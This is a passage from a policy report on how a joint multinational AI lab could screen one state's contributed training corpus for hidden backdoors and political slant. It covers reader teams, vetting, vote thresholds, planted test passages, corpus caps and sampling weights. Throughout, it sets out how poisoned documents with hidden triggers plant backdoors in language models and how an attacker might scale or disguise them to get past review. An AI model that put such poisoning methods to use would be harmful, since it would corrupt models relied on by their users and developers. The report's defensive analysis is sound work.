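If the lab allows six months for the review, its six readers have about 4,800 hours between them. A 400-word document takes two minutes to read at 200 words a minute, and it seems reasonable to allow three more for comparing the translation with the original and recording a judgement. The numbers in this plan are only illustrative.

| Material | Documents | Outside readers per document | Hours |
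|---|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus, searched by AI agents and simpler software | 10,000,000 | None | 0 |
| Garbled, duplicate or wrong-language pages | As many as the software finds | None; other lab staff check samples | 0 |
| Samples from groups that the agents flag | 5,000 | One, and a second for the 1,000 most doubtful | 500 |
| Individually flagged documents, drawn at random | 12,000 | One | 1,000 |
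| Documents on politically sensitive subjects | 10,000 | Two | 1,667 |
| Random documents from the whole corpus | 3,000 | Two | 500 |
| Translation checks, rules for the translator, follow-up searches | – | – | 1,133 |

#### What the agents do

The Slovak team avoided having a model read every document because of the cost. That was reasonable for a small research group, but a group of governments can afford it. At the Slovak price, reading the first 400 characters of each of State M's documents would cost about $34,000. Reading whole documents would cost several times more but is worth it, because a planted passage could come at the end. The agents should examine both the originals and the translations, and the lab should use models from more than one developer so that they are less likely to miss the same things.

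#### What one reader sees

When the agents flag a group of similar documents, one reader should judge about 25 of them, mixed with unrelated documents. One reader is enough at first because a false alarm is usually obvious, and a second reader can look at the doubtful cases. The plan allows for 200 flagged groups.

Reading the 12,000 individually flagged documents gives the best chance of finding a backdoor. In the earlier calculation based on coded restaurant reviews, a screening model flagged about 600,000 of State M's documents, including 230 of the 250 poisoned ones. A random 12,000 of those flagged documents would contain four or five poisoned ones on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 99%. If State M had disguised its material well enough that the model flagged only 25 of the 250, that chance would fall to about 40%.

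A reader who gets a poisoned document still has to notice that something is wrong with it. A folk song followed by computer code might look like a clerk's mistake. Readers should therefore report every oddity, however trivial, and an agent should count how often each one appears in the whole corpus.

#### What two readers see

Two readers separately judge each document on borders, wars, leaders and the events listed in the content profile, because readers are most likely to disagree about these. The lab needs a procedure for settling disagreements, and the right procedure depends on who the readers are. The agents can find the relevant documents, but the lab should draw the 10,000 from as many publishers and years as possible, since one newspaper could otherwise fill most of the sample.

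Two readers should also judge the 3,000 random documents to look for common problems that the agents do not flag. If the readers find no example of a problem in this sample, the lab can be about 95% confident that it affects less than 0.1% of the corpus, which could still be almost 10,000 documents. The sample is a poor way to look for a backdoor because it has only about a 7% chance of including any of 250 poisoned documents.

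#### What nobody reads

Under this plan, the readers would see at most 30,000 documents, or 0.3% of the corpus, and only software would examine the rest. The lab should keep State M from learning in advance which documents the readers will see, and no publisher or type of document should be exempt. If State M knew that nobody would read the weather reports, it could hide poisoned text in them.

The lab can estimate how much the agents miss by planting test passages. The six outside readers could write 100 harmless passages, each with an invented trigger, for the lab to insert into a copy of the corpus before the agents search it. If the agents flag only 60, they have probably missed a large share of any real poison too. That share could be even larger than the test suggests, because State M's writers would have had more time and practice than the readers.

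## Building a mixed-nationality review team

The reading plan sends some of State M's documents to one reader and others to two, but it has no rule for resolving disagreements between two readers. Honest readers will disagree fairly often. A reader might also pass poisoned text because State M wants it in the model, or flag harmless text because a rival government wants it out. The lab has to choose its readers with these risks in mind and combine their verdicts under a rule that no single government can exploit.

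### Who can read the language

The lab should start by checking whether State M is the only member that can read its text. Rival states often share a language or use nearly identical ones. A Croatian can read a Serbian newspaper. North and South Koreans write one language in one alphabet, although their vocabularies have diverged. Hindi and Urdu speakers can converse easily, but the languages use different scripts, and formal Hindi borrows from Sanskrit while formal Urdu borrows from Persian and Arabic. An Indian reviewer would have to learn a script and much legal vocabulary to read Pakistani court judgments, but that is much easier than learning a new language.

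The 70% test for a single-state language counts only speakers of the language, so it leaves these people out. A language could pass even if millions of people in a neighboring country could read it.

Some phrases mean different things in closely related languages. A reader commenting on *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article by Smallbones (2021), listed several that differ between Serbian and Croatian. *Zemljina osa*, for example, is the Earth's axis in Serbian and the Earth's wasp in Croatian. Context would soon clear up that example, but a subtler difference could mislead a reviewer. Speakers of a related language would probably notice computer code in a parliamentary debate, but be less reliable on irony or loaded words.

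Emigrants usually know the language best, along with the country's songs and its politicians' nicknames. But their knowledge goes out of date, and some left because they hated the government, so they may judge its newspapers harshly. Members of a minority across the border may speak the language at home but have done all their schooling in another one. They may also live in a state in dispute with the contributor. Foreign scholars read formal prose well and know the history. But there are few of them, and they need visas and access to archives, so State M could put pressure even on a scholar who has no relatives there.

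Suppose that State M's six outside readers are three emigrants, two members of a minority in the state that disputes the Lower Valley, and a foreign historian. One of the emigrants has a mother in State M's capital. All six may be honest, but each could give some member government a reason to object.

### Croatian Wikipedia

A text can stay badly slanted for years even when millions of outsiders can read it. From 2003, volunteers split the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia into Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions, though speakers of each language can understand the others. According to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*, a group of administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers over the site, effectively controlled the Croatian edition from 2011 to 2020. They played down United Nations convictions of Croatians for war crimes in the 1990s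 and favoured the puppet state the Nazis set up in Croatia during the Second World War.

Wikipedia editors began to complain in about 2007, and newspapers in Croatia and elsewhere covered the problem from 2010. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that runs Wikipedia, did not notice the problem, or at least did not address it. Jan Eissfeldt, its head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not properly understood the risk of giving each part of a shared language its own edition.

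Other editors finally got the leading administrator banned in November 2020. The Foundation then commissioned an assessment from an outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian who had analysed organised disinformation for decades. He started work in February 2021, and the Foundation published the results that June without naming him, presumably to protect him from harassment.

A single fluent outsider needed only a few months to document a slant that had lasted about a decade in a public encyclopedia. But he knew where to look because people had complained for years, and a joint lab would not have that help. A slant in a public encyclopedia is also much easier to see than a trigger hidden in a few hundred documents out of 10 million.

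The expert put much of the blame on the split into separate editions, which let people sort themselves by political viewpoint and left them without colleagues who would have argued with them. He recommended that the related editions choose their administrators together and consider merging again. A joint lab could make the same mistake if it formed one team of emigrants and another of State M's own reviewers and gave each team different passages. It would do better to give the same passage to people who are likely to disagree about it.

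The lab should also count independent opinions rather than reviewers. The Foundation described the Croatian group as apparently consisting of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies", and its leader also ran fake accounts. Ten reviewers employed by State M's government should count as one opinion. Two emigrants who belong to the same exile party should also count as one.

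Finally, readers need a direct route to someone with the power to act. The Croatian editors could read the text, but it took them more than ten years to get a result.

### Deciding whom to trust

People fluent in a language often have relatives where it is spoken. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation has struggled with this since it began hiring linguists in the 1980s. After the September 2001 attacks, it appealed for speakers of languages such as Arabic and Pashto and received more than 20,000 applications within a month.

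The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General (2004), in *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Program*, found that the FBI hired one contract linguist for every 13 to 19 applicants it processed. The rest failed a language test, a security interview, a polygraph (lie detector) test or a background investigation. Successful applicants waited about 13 months. At those rates, a joint lab would need between 78 and 114 applicants to hire six readers, and its six-month review would be over before any of them started. The lab would have to begin vetting long before the corpus arrived and be much less selective than the FBI.

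The FBI checked the linguists' work less rigorously than their backgrounds. Its policy was to review every experienced linguist's work once a year, but by April 2004 the four offices in the audit had completed reviews for only 151 of their 258 experienced linguists. Of those reviews, 17 (11%) were unsatisfactory. Supervisors agreed with the policy, but they needed the same scarce people for urgent translation. A lab with six readers would be tempted to skip reviews too. The FBI's shortage continued, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts's summary of a later audit, which found that the bureau had fewer linguists than in 2005 and had missed its hiring goals in 12 of 14 critical languages.

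#### A complaint about a fellow translator

Sibel Edmonds translated for the FBI from September 2001 to March 2002. She made nearly a dozen allegations about a co-worker that together amounted to an accusation of possible espionage. In *A Review of the FBI's Actions* (2005), the Office of the Inspector General found documents or other witnesses that supported many of her main allegations. It did not find that anyone had spied, and left that question to the FBI.

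One of Edmonds's allegations was that her co-worker's work was poor, which she took as a sign of a security problem. The evidence clearly supported her about the quality, but the FBI's security officer treated it as a performance issue and left it to others. He also didn't check records that would have supported some of her other claims. The FBI then ended Edmonds's contract. The Office of the Inspector General believed this was mainly because of her complaints, but the FBI disagreed.

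The FBI case is useful to a joint lab because nobody can tell from one missed passage whether the reader was dishonest or careless. The lab needs a long record of each reader's verdicts to see whether the misses favour one government. The FBI could not have compiled such a record because its computers kept only the name of the last person to work on an item. The Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI record everyone who handled each item, give linguists written guidance, and have supervisors decide who reviews what.

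#### Extra scrutiny for people with foreign ties

In 2002 the FBI began giving repeated security interviews and polygraph tests to some linguists who had passed its vetting. It later extended the scheme to other staff. By 2015 the scheme covered nearly 1,000 people, and the FBI also examined their travel, electronic communications and downloads (*F.B.I. Employees With Ties Abroad See Security Bias*, The New York Times, 2015).

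The security concern is coercion. A foreign intelligence service could threaten to harm a linguist's friend or relative abroad unless the linguist cooperated. This could work even on a loyal person, so a good record offers little reassurance. An emigrant who detests State M's government may still do what it asks to protect his or her mother in the capital.

The results of the scheme do not show how common this is. By May 2004 the FBI had completed 193 reviews and suspended 12 linguists because of deceptive or inconclusive polygraphs. It had already reinstated two and was still investigating the other ten. Between 2005 and 2008, when the scheme covered about 300 contract linguists, six of them were suspended or lost their clearance. The FBI would not tell The New York Times why. Inconclusive polygraphs are poor evidence, and a low number of suspensions could mean that the scheme deterred spies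 or that there were hardly any.

The argument that the scheme was discriminatory is that it burdened people for the same background that got them hired. The FBI did not tell them precisely why it had included them. They apparently had no appeal, and no way out except to cut all ties with family and friends abroad. The FBI hired Gamal Abdel-Hafiz, who was born in Egypt, as a linguist in 1994 and put him in the scheme in 2012. He said he no longer received all the secret information he needed for his job. The FBI replied that inclusion was not a punishment and did not affect careers.

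*Screening the System* (University of Nebraska Press, 2017) draws a parallel with the treatment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and argues that the authorities are speculating about the danger. The Guardian reported calls for James Comey, then the FBI's director, to limit what it described as open-ended investigation of foreign-born officials.

A joint lab can take the danger of coercion seriously without copying the FBI's scheme. FBI linguists handled secrets they could give away, whereas the lab's readers would mostly handle text that State M already has. A coerced reader could approve poisoned text or tell State M which documents the lab was reading, but the lab can limit both harms by controlling the reader's work instead of their private life.

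The lab should ask every reader, wherever they were born, about close relatives, property, pensions and citizenship in any member state. It should use the answers to decide which passages each reader gets and who they are paired with, and it should let readers see and challenge those decisions. It should not require anyone to break off contact with a parent to keep the job.

Readers also need protection. State M should learn the team's verdict on a document but not who reached it, and a reader should be able to turn down a subject without explaining why. Only a few staff should have access to the record of who read what. These measures may not be enough for a small language, because everyone in an emigrant community may know who has taken a job reading court files.

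### Matching readers to dialect and context

An honest, fluent reader can still be the wrong person to review a particular passage. Meta faced this problem on a large scale in May 2021, when it had to moderate posts in Arabic and Hebrew during an escalation of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked for a review by an entity "not associated with either side", according to Meta's *Israel Palestine HRDD Implementation update 2025* (2025). Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which finished its review in 2022. BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and analysed cases in both languages, including decisions by human moderators and by software.

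Lawfare quotes a finding that some of Meta's actions affecting Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users followed from its interpretation of its legal obligations, and others were errors. Better-matched readers could help only with the errors. If a joint lab's standard were unfair to State M, even excellent readers who applied it consistently would reach unfair results.

A Moroccan and a Palestinian who both speak Arabic can read a newspaper in standard Arabic, but the Moroccan may misread a joke or an insult in Palestinian dialect. During the 2021 escalation in Israel and Palestine, Meta's special operations centre employed regional experts as well as native speakers of Arabic and Hebrew. Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine* lists the centre among the practices that BSR considered good.

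The lab should record which dialects, subjects and decades each reader knows. State M's court judgments are probably in a standard written form that all six can read. Comments copied from a newspaper's website might be in the Lower Valley dialect, which perhaps only the two readers from the disputing state understand. They are also the readers State M is most likely to accuse of bad faith. Nobody could judge the comments without them, but State M could fairly object if the lab relied on them alone. The lab could pair one of them with an emigrant, who would not catch every allusion but could check that a claimed meaning made sense in context.

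BSR's use of cases in both languages is also worth copying. A 20% flag rate for State M's articles about the valley means little without a comparison. If a similar team using the same standard flags 5% of the other state's articles about the valley, the lab should find out whether the difference comes from the text or the readers.

### Open Skies as a model for joint inspection

State M will want its own people present during the review. Rival armed forces accepted a similar arrangement under the Treaty on Open Skies, which came into force in 2002 and let members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2019) counted 1,500 flights by October 2019.

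For observation flights under the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002), the observed state could normally put two monitors and an interpreter aboard the other state's aircraft, plus a monitor for each station that controlled the cameras and other sensors. Both states watched the film being sealed in containers, and the observed state could have a copy. Hartwig Spitzer, a physicist who followed the treaty from the beginning, writes that the images' authenticity is largely undisputed (Spitzer, 2019, in *Cooperative transparency*).

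The state being overflown could object to a flight plan for reasons such as bad weather or a closed airfield, but it could not put any part of its territory off limits. If it refused a flight, it had to send every other member a written explanation within seven days.

In a joint lab, observers from the contributing state could confirm that the files under review match the files it delivered, and its interpreters could explain phrases that puzzle the readers. Once the reading is over, they could see which documents the lab sampled. They should not be able to exempt a publisher from review or choose the readers, and they should put any objection in writing and send it to every member.

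The treaty's rule on personnel would not work in the lab. Each state submitted a list of up to 400 people, and any other state had 30 days to reject a name. If the same rule applied to only six readers, State M could reject everyone who knew its politics well. State M should have to show a specific conflict of interest to reject a reader.

The comparison with Open Skies also fails at a more basic level. Open Skies gave both sides the same photographs, and each government interpreted them privately. The members of a joint lab would have the same text from the start, but they would have to agree on what it means.

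The observing state also chose the flight path, whereas State M chooses which documents to hand over and can leave out unflattering ones. The lab could get closer to an inspection by asking for full catalogues of State M's newspapers and schoolbooks, then picking some of the issues and editions itself. It might then find coverage of a famine that State M's own selection had left out.

A government that distrusted an Open Skies image could check it against commercial satellite images. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the treaty limited resolution to 30 centimetres, while commercial satellites offered 25. Reviewers may have no second source for checking an old schoolbook from State M.

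Open Skies also shows the risk of giving each member a veto. Spitzer reports that a dispute over Georgia's refusal to accept Russian flights stopped all members' flights in 2018. The United States later withdrew from the treaty (The Moscow Times, 2021). If the lab's review needs every member's consent at each step, State M can stop it without persuading the other members.

### How many flags should stop a passage

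Suppose three people read each passage. One of them always passes State M's text, whether out of loyalty or fear. The other two are honest, and each notices a poisoned passage with probability 0.6. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them flags it is

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

If one flag is enough to stop a passage, the team stops 84% of the poison. If it takes a majority, both honest readers have to notice the poison, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If it takes all three, State M's reader can let all the poison through by not flagging it.

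If one flag is enough to stop a passage, the team will also stop a lot of clean text. Suppose two honest readers each wrongly flag 8% of clean passages. The team then stops 1 − 0.92², or about 15%, of them. If one reader actually works for State M's rival and flags 30% of clean passages, the share rises to 1 − 0.92 × 0.70, or about 36%.

| Flags needed | Poison stopped, three honest readers | Poison stopped, one always passes | Clean text stopped, one always passes | Clean text stopped, one always passes and one flags 30% |
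|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 84% | 15% | 36% |
| Two | 65% | 36% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| Three | 22% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The one-flag rule works better than a majority vote against members who want to get poison in. A single reader who always passes text cuts the share of poisoned text caught from 65% to 36% under a majority vote, but only from 94% to 84% under the one-flag rule. The one-flag rule is worse against members who want to keep State M's text out. A committee of governments would still choose a majority vote, probably because it looks fair.

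The calculation assumes that the honest readers miss different things. If both left State M 30 years ago, both may fail to recognize a recent song. If they always miss the same passages, the second reader adds nothing and the one-flag rule stops only 60%. The lab gains more from a second reader with a different background than from one with the same background and slightly better grammar.

#### Treating a flag as a request for a second look

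The lab can avoid most of the trade-off if a single flag pauses a passage and somebody else decides whether to remove it. Suppose this adjudicator upholds 90% of flags on poisoned passages and dismisses 90% of flags on clean ones. If one reader always passed text, the lab would remove about 76% of the poison and only 1.5% of the clean text. If another reader flagged 30% of clean passages, the loss of clean text would rise to 3.6%. A majority vote removes less than half as much poison. The 90% figures are guesses, but this method would still work much better than a majority vote if the adjudicator were right only 75% of the time.

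A reader acting in bad faith could still waste much of the adjudicator's time by flagging clean documents. The reading plan gives 10,000 politically sensitive documents to two readers each. If almost all are clean, two honest readers would flag about 1,500 of them, which would take the adjudicator about 380 hours at 15 minutes each. A pair that included the bad-faith reader would flag about 3,600, which would take about 890 hours. The reading plan allows each person only about 800 hours over the six months. If the lab paired its six readers at random, only a third of the documents would go to the bad-faith reader, and the adjudicator would need about 550 hours in total.

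### Making bad faith difficult

#### Random assignment and blind duplicate reading

Readers should never choose their own documents, because one who knew what State M had planted might quietly take all the poisoned ones. Software should assign the documents at random instead. Under the plan, each of the 12,000 individually flagged documents would go to a single reader, and on average four or five of them would be poisoned. If every reader notices 60% of the poisoned documents they read, the team has about a 94% chance of noticing at least one. With random assignment, that chance falls only to about 90% if one of the six readers approves every document.

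When two people read the same document, neither should know the other's identity or decision. They should also have different ties, so the lab should not, for example, pair two readers from the disputing state on documents about the Lower Valley. Within these limits, the lab should change the pairs constantly so that two people cannot easily agree to cover for each other.

A second reader should also re-read some of the documents that only one reader has passed. The FBI began doing this after its 2004 audit. The *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (Office of the Inspector General, 2005) describes a new policy under which reviewers checked randomly selected material that a linguist had marked "Not Pertinent". The reviews were to be anonymous whenever possible. For new linguists, reviewers checked everything from the first 40 hours of work, then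 random samples from the next 80 hours. The policy was too new for auditors to test whether offices followed it. A joint lab could re-read 500 passed documents in about 42 hours, which the plan's reserve could easily cover.

#### Planted test passages

Test passages can measure readers as well as AI agents. Each of the six readers could write ten passages for the other five, so that everyone faces 50 tests mixed in with ordinary work. An honest reader who notices 60% of the tests would flag about 30, while one who notices as many but deliberately ignores half of them would flag about 15. If the lab looked more closely at anyone who flagged 22 or fewer, it would pick out about 99% of the readers who ignore half and less than 2% of the honest ones.

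A reader who scores low on these tests may be tired or may not know the dialect, so the lab should talk with the reader and offer some retraining before anyone mentions sabotage. A high score does not prove honesty, because State M could tell its reader to do the job well but ignore one particular song. Only another reader who sees the same song can protect the lab against that. The tests should also include clean passages about disputed subjects, to show which readers flag too much.

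#### Written reasons

A reader who flags a document should identify the passage, quote the part of the agreed standard that it breaks, and explain in English anything that a foreigner would miss. Calling the passage propaganda is not enough. Readers who pass a politically sensitive document should also write a sentence explaining why, since otherwise passing is always easier than flagging.

Requiring written reasons makes it laborious to flag text in bad faith, and leaves evidence. If one reader objects to "rejoined" in State M's newspapers hundreds of times but passes equally loaded words in the neighbour's, anyone on the team can see the pattern. Written reasons are less effective against readers who pass text in bad faith, because "nothing unusual here" is easy to write and often true. Another member of staff should rewrite the reasons before State M receives them, because in a small community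 a writing style can identify its author.

#### A neutral adjudicator

The Croatian case suggests that an ideal adjudicator would be a native speaker from outside with long experience of disinformation. There may be nobody like that available who speaks State M's language. If the historian took the job, the lab would lose one of its six readers.

The adjudicator does not have to know the language and can rely on interpreters, as a judge can. The outside reader who flagged a passage would explain the objection in writing, and an interpreter from State M could dispute the translation. If they disagreed about a word, the adjudicator could ask another outside reader what it means, without revealing which side had proposed which meaning. This would be slow, so the lab should reserve it for passages where the translation could change the verdict.

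The members should agree in advance that the adjudicator's decision on a passage is binding. BSR could only advise Meta, which initially said it would carry out ten of the 21 recommendations and part of another four, study six, and take no further action on one, according to Lawfare. Companies normally treat consultants this way, but if a joint lab treated its adjudicator's decisions as advice, the strongest member could decide which ones counted.

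The adjudicator should come from a state that has no dispute with State M and no close alliance with it, and should have a fixed term so that an unhappy government cannot have them dismissed halfway through the review. State M and its main rival could each reject one or two candidates. If they could reject as many as they liked, the post might stay empty.

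## Limiting how much one contributor supplies

Even a well-run team will miss some poison, so the lab may also want to limit how much of State M's text it uses. It could do this in three ways. A corpus cap limits State M's share of the joint corpus, which is now 1%. A language cap limits State M's share of the text in its own language, which may be close to 100%. The lab could also limit the sampling weight, which is the share of training that State M's text fills divided by its share of the corpus. At a sampling weight of 20, State M's 1% of the corpus would fill 20% of training.

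### What a cap does to each kind of poison

A corpus cap does little against a backdoor. If the members cut State M from 1% of the corpus to 0.1%, it would still supply a million documents, 4,000 times the 250 that planted a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. If State M chose which documents to withdraw, it could keep all 250 poisoned ones. A language cap is no better, because text from other writers doesn't contain the trigger. The number of poisoned documents needed varies with the planted behaviour. In *SilentCall* (2026), a backdoor that made an AI agent use software tools covertly never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned fine-tuning examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. State M could still include 750 poisoned documents in its million.

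A corpus cap works against a slant only if the training data also includes other people's writing on the subject, probably in the same language. Suppose State M supplies 10,000 articles praising its land reform, and independent writers have published 1,000 that criticise it. By the earlier reasoning about shares of the data, the model would learn to give State M's account about 91% of the time. If the lab kept only a tenth of State M's articles, that would fall to 50%. Without any independent articles, the figure would stay at 100%, however small the cap.

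A modest cut may also have no visible effect. In the largest model that Graf and colleagues trained, cutting the share of poison tenfold from its highest level hardly weakened the slant, and only a further tenfold cut made much difference.

A corpus cap is more useful against text that is simply bad. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of the training text and measured how well each model predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share. A cap would therefore limit the harm if State M delivered millions of badly scanned pages, whether by accident or on purpose.

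### A random cut after delivery

The lab can get more protection from the same cut if it takes all 10 million documents and then keeps a random tenth. State M can't choose which documents the lab keeps. If it planted 250 documents, about 25 would remain, and almost certainly fewer than 45. Souly and colleagues could not plant their backdoor with 100 documents, so 25 would probably be too few.

A contributor that expects the cut can plant 2,500 documents instead, so that about 250 survive. But this makes the poison ten times as common in the delivery. Under the reading plan, the chance that the random sample of 3,000 documents includes a poisoned one would rise from about 7% to 53%. Even if software flagged only one poisoned document in ten, the chance that a reader sees one among the flagged documents would rise from about 40% to more than 99%.

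State M might try putting several copies of the trigger in each document. This could be inefficient, since Souly and colleagues found that a model needed more poisoned examples when many of them came in the same batch (the texts the model processes in one training step). But copies inside one document may behave differently.

A random cut does not change the proportions within State M's text. If the cut kept a tenth of the documents, about 3,000 of the 30,000 articles with the sentence about the Lower Valley would remain.

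The lab should draw the sample only after State M has delivered everything, with observers from State M and a rival present. It should keep the full delivery so that its agents can search all of it. Taking a random sample is easy. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swiss model trained on 1,811 languages. For 20 large languages, the team began with the best third of the available web text. For the rest, it took a random third to keep the languages in their natural proportions. A joint lab could use the same procedure for security.

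### How sampling weight can undo a cap

Developers of multilingual models often show small languages more than their size would justify, because otherwise the model would hardly see them. A common rule makes each language's share of training proportional to its size raised to a power *a*:

training share of language *i* = *s<sub>i</sub><sup>a</sup>* / (*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*a*</sup> + *s*<sub>2</sub><sup>*a*</sup> + …)

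Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the language's share of the corpus. If *a* = 1, every language keeps its natural share, and if *a* = 0, all languages get equal shares.

Suppose the joint corpus had only two languages, with State M's making up 1%, and the lab set *a* = 0.3. Then 0.01<sup>0.3</sup> is 0.251 and 0.99<sup>0.3</sup> is 0.997. State M's language would make up 0.251 / (0.251 + 0.997), or about 20%, of the training tokens. If the lab trained on as many tokens as the corpus contains, it would use each of State M's documents about 20 times.

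If the lab then cut State M's text to 0.1% of the corpus but kept the same rule, State M's share of training would fall only to 11%. The model would train on each of State M's remaining documents about 112 times.

| Power *a* | Share of training, full contribution (1%) | Showings per document | Share of training after a cut to 0.1% | Showings per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
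| 0.7 | 3.9% | 4 | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 9 | 3.1% | 31 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 20 | 11% | 112 |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 500 |

The same problem weakens the random cut. With *a* = 0.3, 250 planted documents would be shown about 5,000 times in total without the cut, and the 25 left after it would still be shown about 2,800 times.

With more than two languages, each one's share is smaller. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), which uses *a* = 0.3, English gets 19.38% of training when there are 12 languages and 5.68% when there are 200. But the ratio between any two languages depends only on their sizes, so cutting State M's text would still reduce its training share by a much smaller percentage than its document count.

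### From XLM-R to the models of 2026

XLM-R and mT5, multilingual models that Facebook and Google published in 2020 and 2021, both used a power of 0.3. The corpus behind mT5 had more than 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) showed that, with a training budget of a trillion tokens, the rule repeated the text of the smallest languages over 100 times. Large models then began to overfit, learning the repeated text too closely and getting worse at predicting new text in those languages. The smallest of the three models tested showed no obvious overfitting, so earlier work on small models may have missed the problem.

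UniMax directly limits how many times a language's text is repeated. Starting with the smallest language, it divides the remaining training budget equally among the remaining languages. If an equal share would repeat a language's text more than *N* times, that text is used *N* times and the other languages divide what is left. With *N* = 4, State M's full contribution would fill 4% of training in the two-language example. After the tenfold cut it would fill 0.4%, so the cap would reduce the state's share of training by the same factor as its contribution.

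Developers have not settled on one method since. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* still follows the XLM-R rule, while Bergmanis and colleagues repeated no language's text more than 2.5 times when they built Tilde's model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept languages in their natural proportions. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), the developers of a small model tried both the power rule and UniMax, but both made the model worse at large languages, so they did not boost small ones.

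Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, that boosting small languages can lower a model's English scores. They trained models on up to 400 languages, with English always making up 40% of the text. With 400 languages, the model scored 49.6% on English tests when the other languages kept their natural proportions, but 42.1% under the power rule with *a* = 0.3. One reason they give is that the rule increases the share of noisy text, which is common in very small languages. Other members of a joint lab would therefore have a reason besides security to keep State M's sampling weight low.

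Some developers also change the weights during training. *mmBERT* (2025), a model for analysing text, lowered the power from 0.7 to 0.3 as training went on and added most of its 1,833 languages only at the end. *Marco-MoE* (2026) added nine languages, including Kazakh and Nepali, after 4.1 trillion of its 5.1 trillion tokens. A joint lab should be wary of this, because a slanted newspaper would probably have more influence if it came last. The lab would lose little by mixing State M's text in evenly from the start. Foroutan and colleagues tried several orders and found that the order made little difference to how good the model ended up at most of the non-English languages.

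### Whether repeated showings count

Sampling weight matters for backdoors only if showing a model one poisoned document 20 times has a similar effect to planting 20 documents. Direct comparisons are hard to find, but some indirect evidence suggests that repetition counts. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned text to learn a backdoor. If they are right, each showing helps the attacker by adding another step.

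Repeating a few texts can give a model a slant. Graf and colleagues used only 40 short texts, totalling roughly 2,000 tokens, in each test. At the lowest share of poison, their largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, so each text must have appeared around 260 times. The model then favoured the promoted company in statements that were not among the 40. Thousands of different texts might have worked even better, but the team did not test this.

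The benefit of repetition seems to run out. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training* (2026), models learned more from a text for about 20 showings, then their performance levelled off and fell sharply. When the larger models also saw nine paraphrases, they kept improving until about 40. But the drop largely disappeared when each batch contained more unrelated text. A joint lab would train with large batches, so it should not expect poison to stop working after 20 showings.

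The Swiss team excluded some tokens from the training loss, which largely prevented their model from reproducing passages word for word, even those it was trained on 128 times. This helps protect copyright and privacy, but a model can still learn a backdoor or a slant from documents it cannot reproduce.

It is safest to count every time a document is shown in training, instead of counting each document once. With Tilde's limit of 2.5 showings per document, the 25 planted documents that survive a random cut would get about 63 showings, fewer than the 100 documents that failed. The members should agree on the limit before training starts, because there will be pressure to raise it. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that the best number of repeats for a scarce language grows with the training budget.

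### When nearly all the text comes from one state

A language cap works only if the lab has text from someone other than State M. If the lab has a million independent documents in the language and wants State M to supply no more than half of the total, it can use only a million of State M's 10 million. If it has 50,000 independent documents, the same cap would leave the model with at most 100,000 documents, which is very little to learn the language from.

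#### Web crawls

The web is the obvious place to look, and Bergmanis and colleagues took most of their text from public web collections, but the quality is often poor. Chung and colleagues note that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mT5's corpus were well-formed Marathi, and half were in other languages. Their stricter language check removed 86% of the Welsh documents. Bergmanis and colleagues found unsafe material and bad machine translations when they checked the 300 most common sites in each language.

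Web text is not always independent of the government either, as the official phrases on Chinese company websites showed. Independent outlets are also more likely to block crawlers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues lost about 4% of their non-English text when they removed sites that had opted out of AI training. A joint lab that did the same might lose the articles it most needed, so it should offer to pay independent newspapers for their archives.

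Anyone, including State M and its rivals, can plant text on the web. Graf and colleagues suggest removing readers' comments, or comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as riskier. The lab could also prefer pages collected before anyone proposed a joint lab, when nobody had a reason to target its model.

#### Emigrant newspapers

Emigrants often publish newspapers that their old government does not control, and these can supply a useful amount of text. A weekly paper with 30,000 words an issue would produce 78 million words in 50 years, about 2% of what State M supplied. Ten such papers would provide about two million documents of average length, if the lab could get every issue scanned.

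These papers have their own slants, and their vocabulary may be decades out of date. A model that learned State M's language mainly from them might reproduce both. The lab should apply the same limits to emigrant publishers as to State M, and count any paper that a rival government funds as part of that government's contribution. Otherwise a rival could use the language cap to get its own propaganda into the training data.

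#### Libraries abroad

Foreign university libraries may hold State M's newspapers and schoolbooks. These give the government's view, as State M's delivery does, so adding them would not reduce a slant much. But State M cannot alter the libraries' copies, so the lab could compare them with what it received and look for added passages or missing issues. If a library's 1994 newspapers report protests in the Lower Valley and the delivered versions don't, the members could ask State M about that omission.

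### What a cap costs the speakers

A tenfold cut would reduce State M's text from about 5 billion tokens to 500 million. For comparison, Tilde's collection has less than 5 billion tokens of Macedonian and about 500 million of Maltese. People who use the model in State M's language would notice worse writing. Bergmanis and colleagues cite a finding that general models such as Llama 3 made a mistake in about one word in six when writing freely in languages they covered poorly.

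Text in a related language can make up for some of the loss. Foroutan and colleagues trained models on groups of Slavic and Cyrillic-script languages, plus a large share of English or Russian. Russian helped the smaller languages slightly more than English did, but only when they had very little text of their own. This may not reassure State M if the nearest large language is its rival's.

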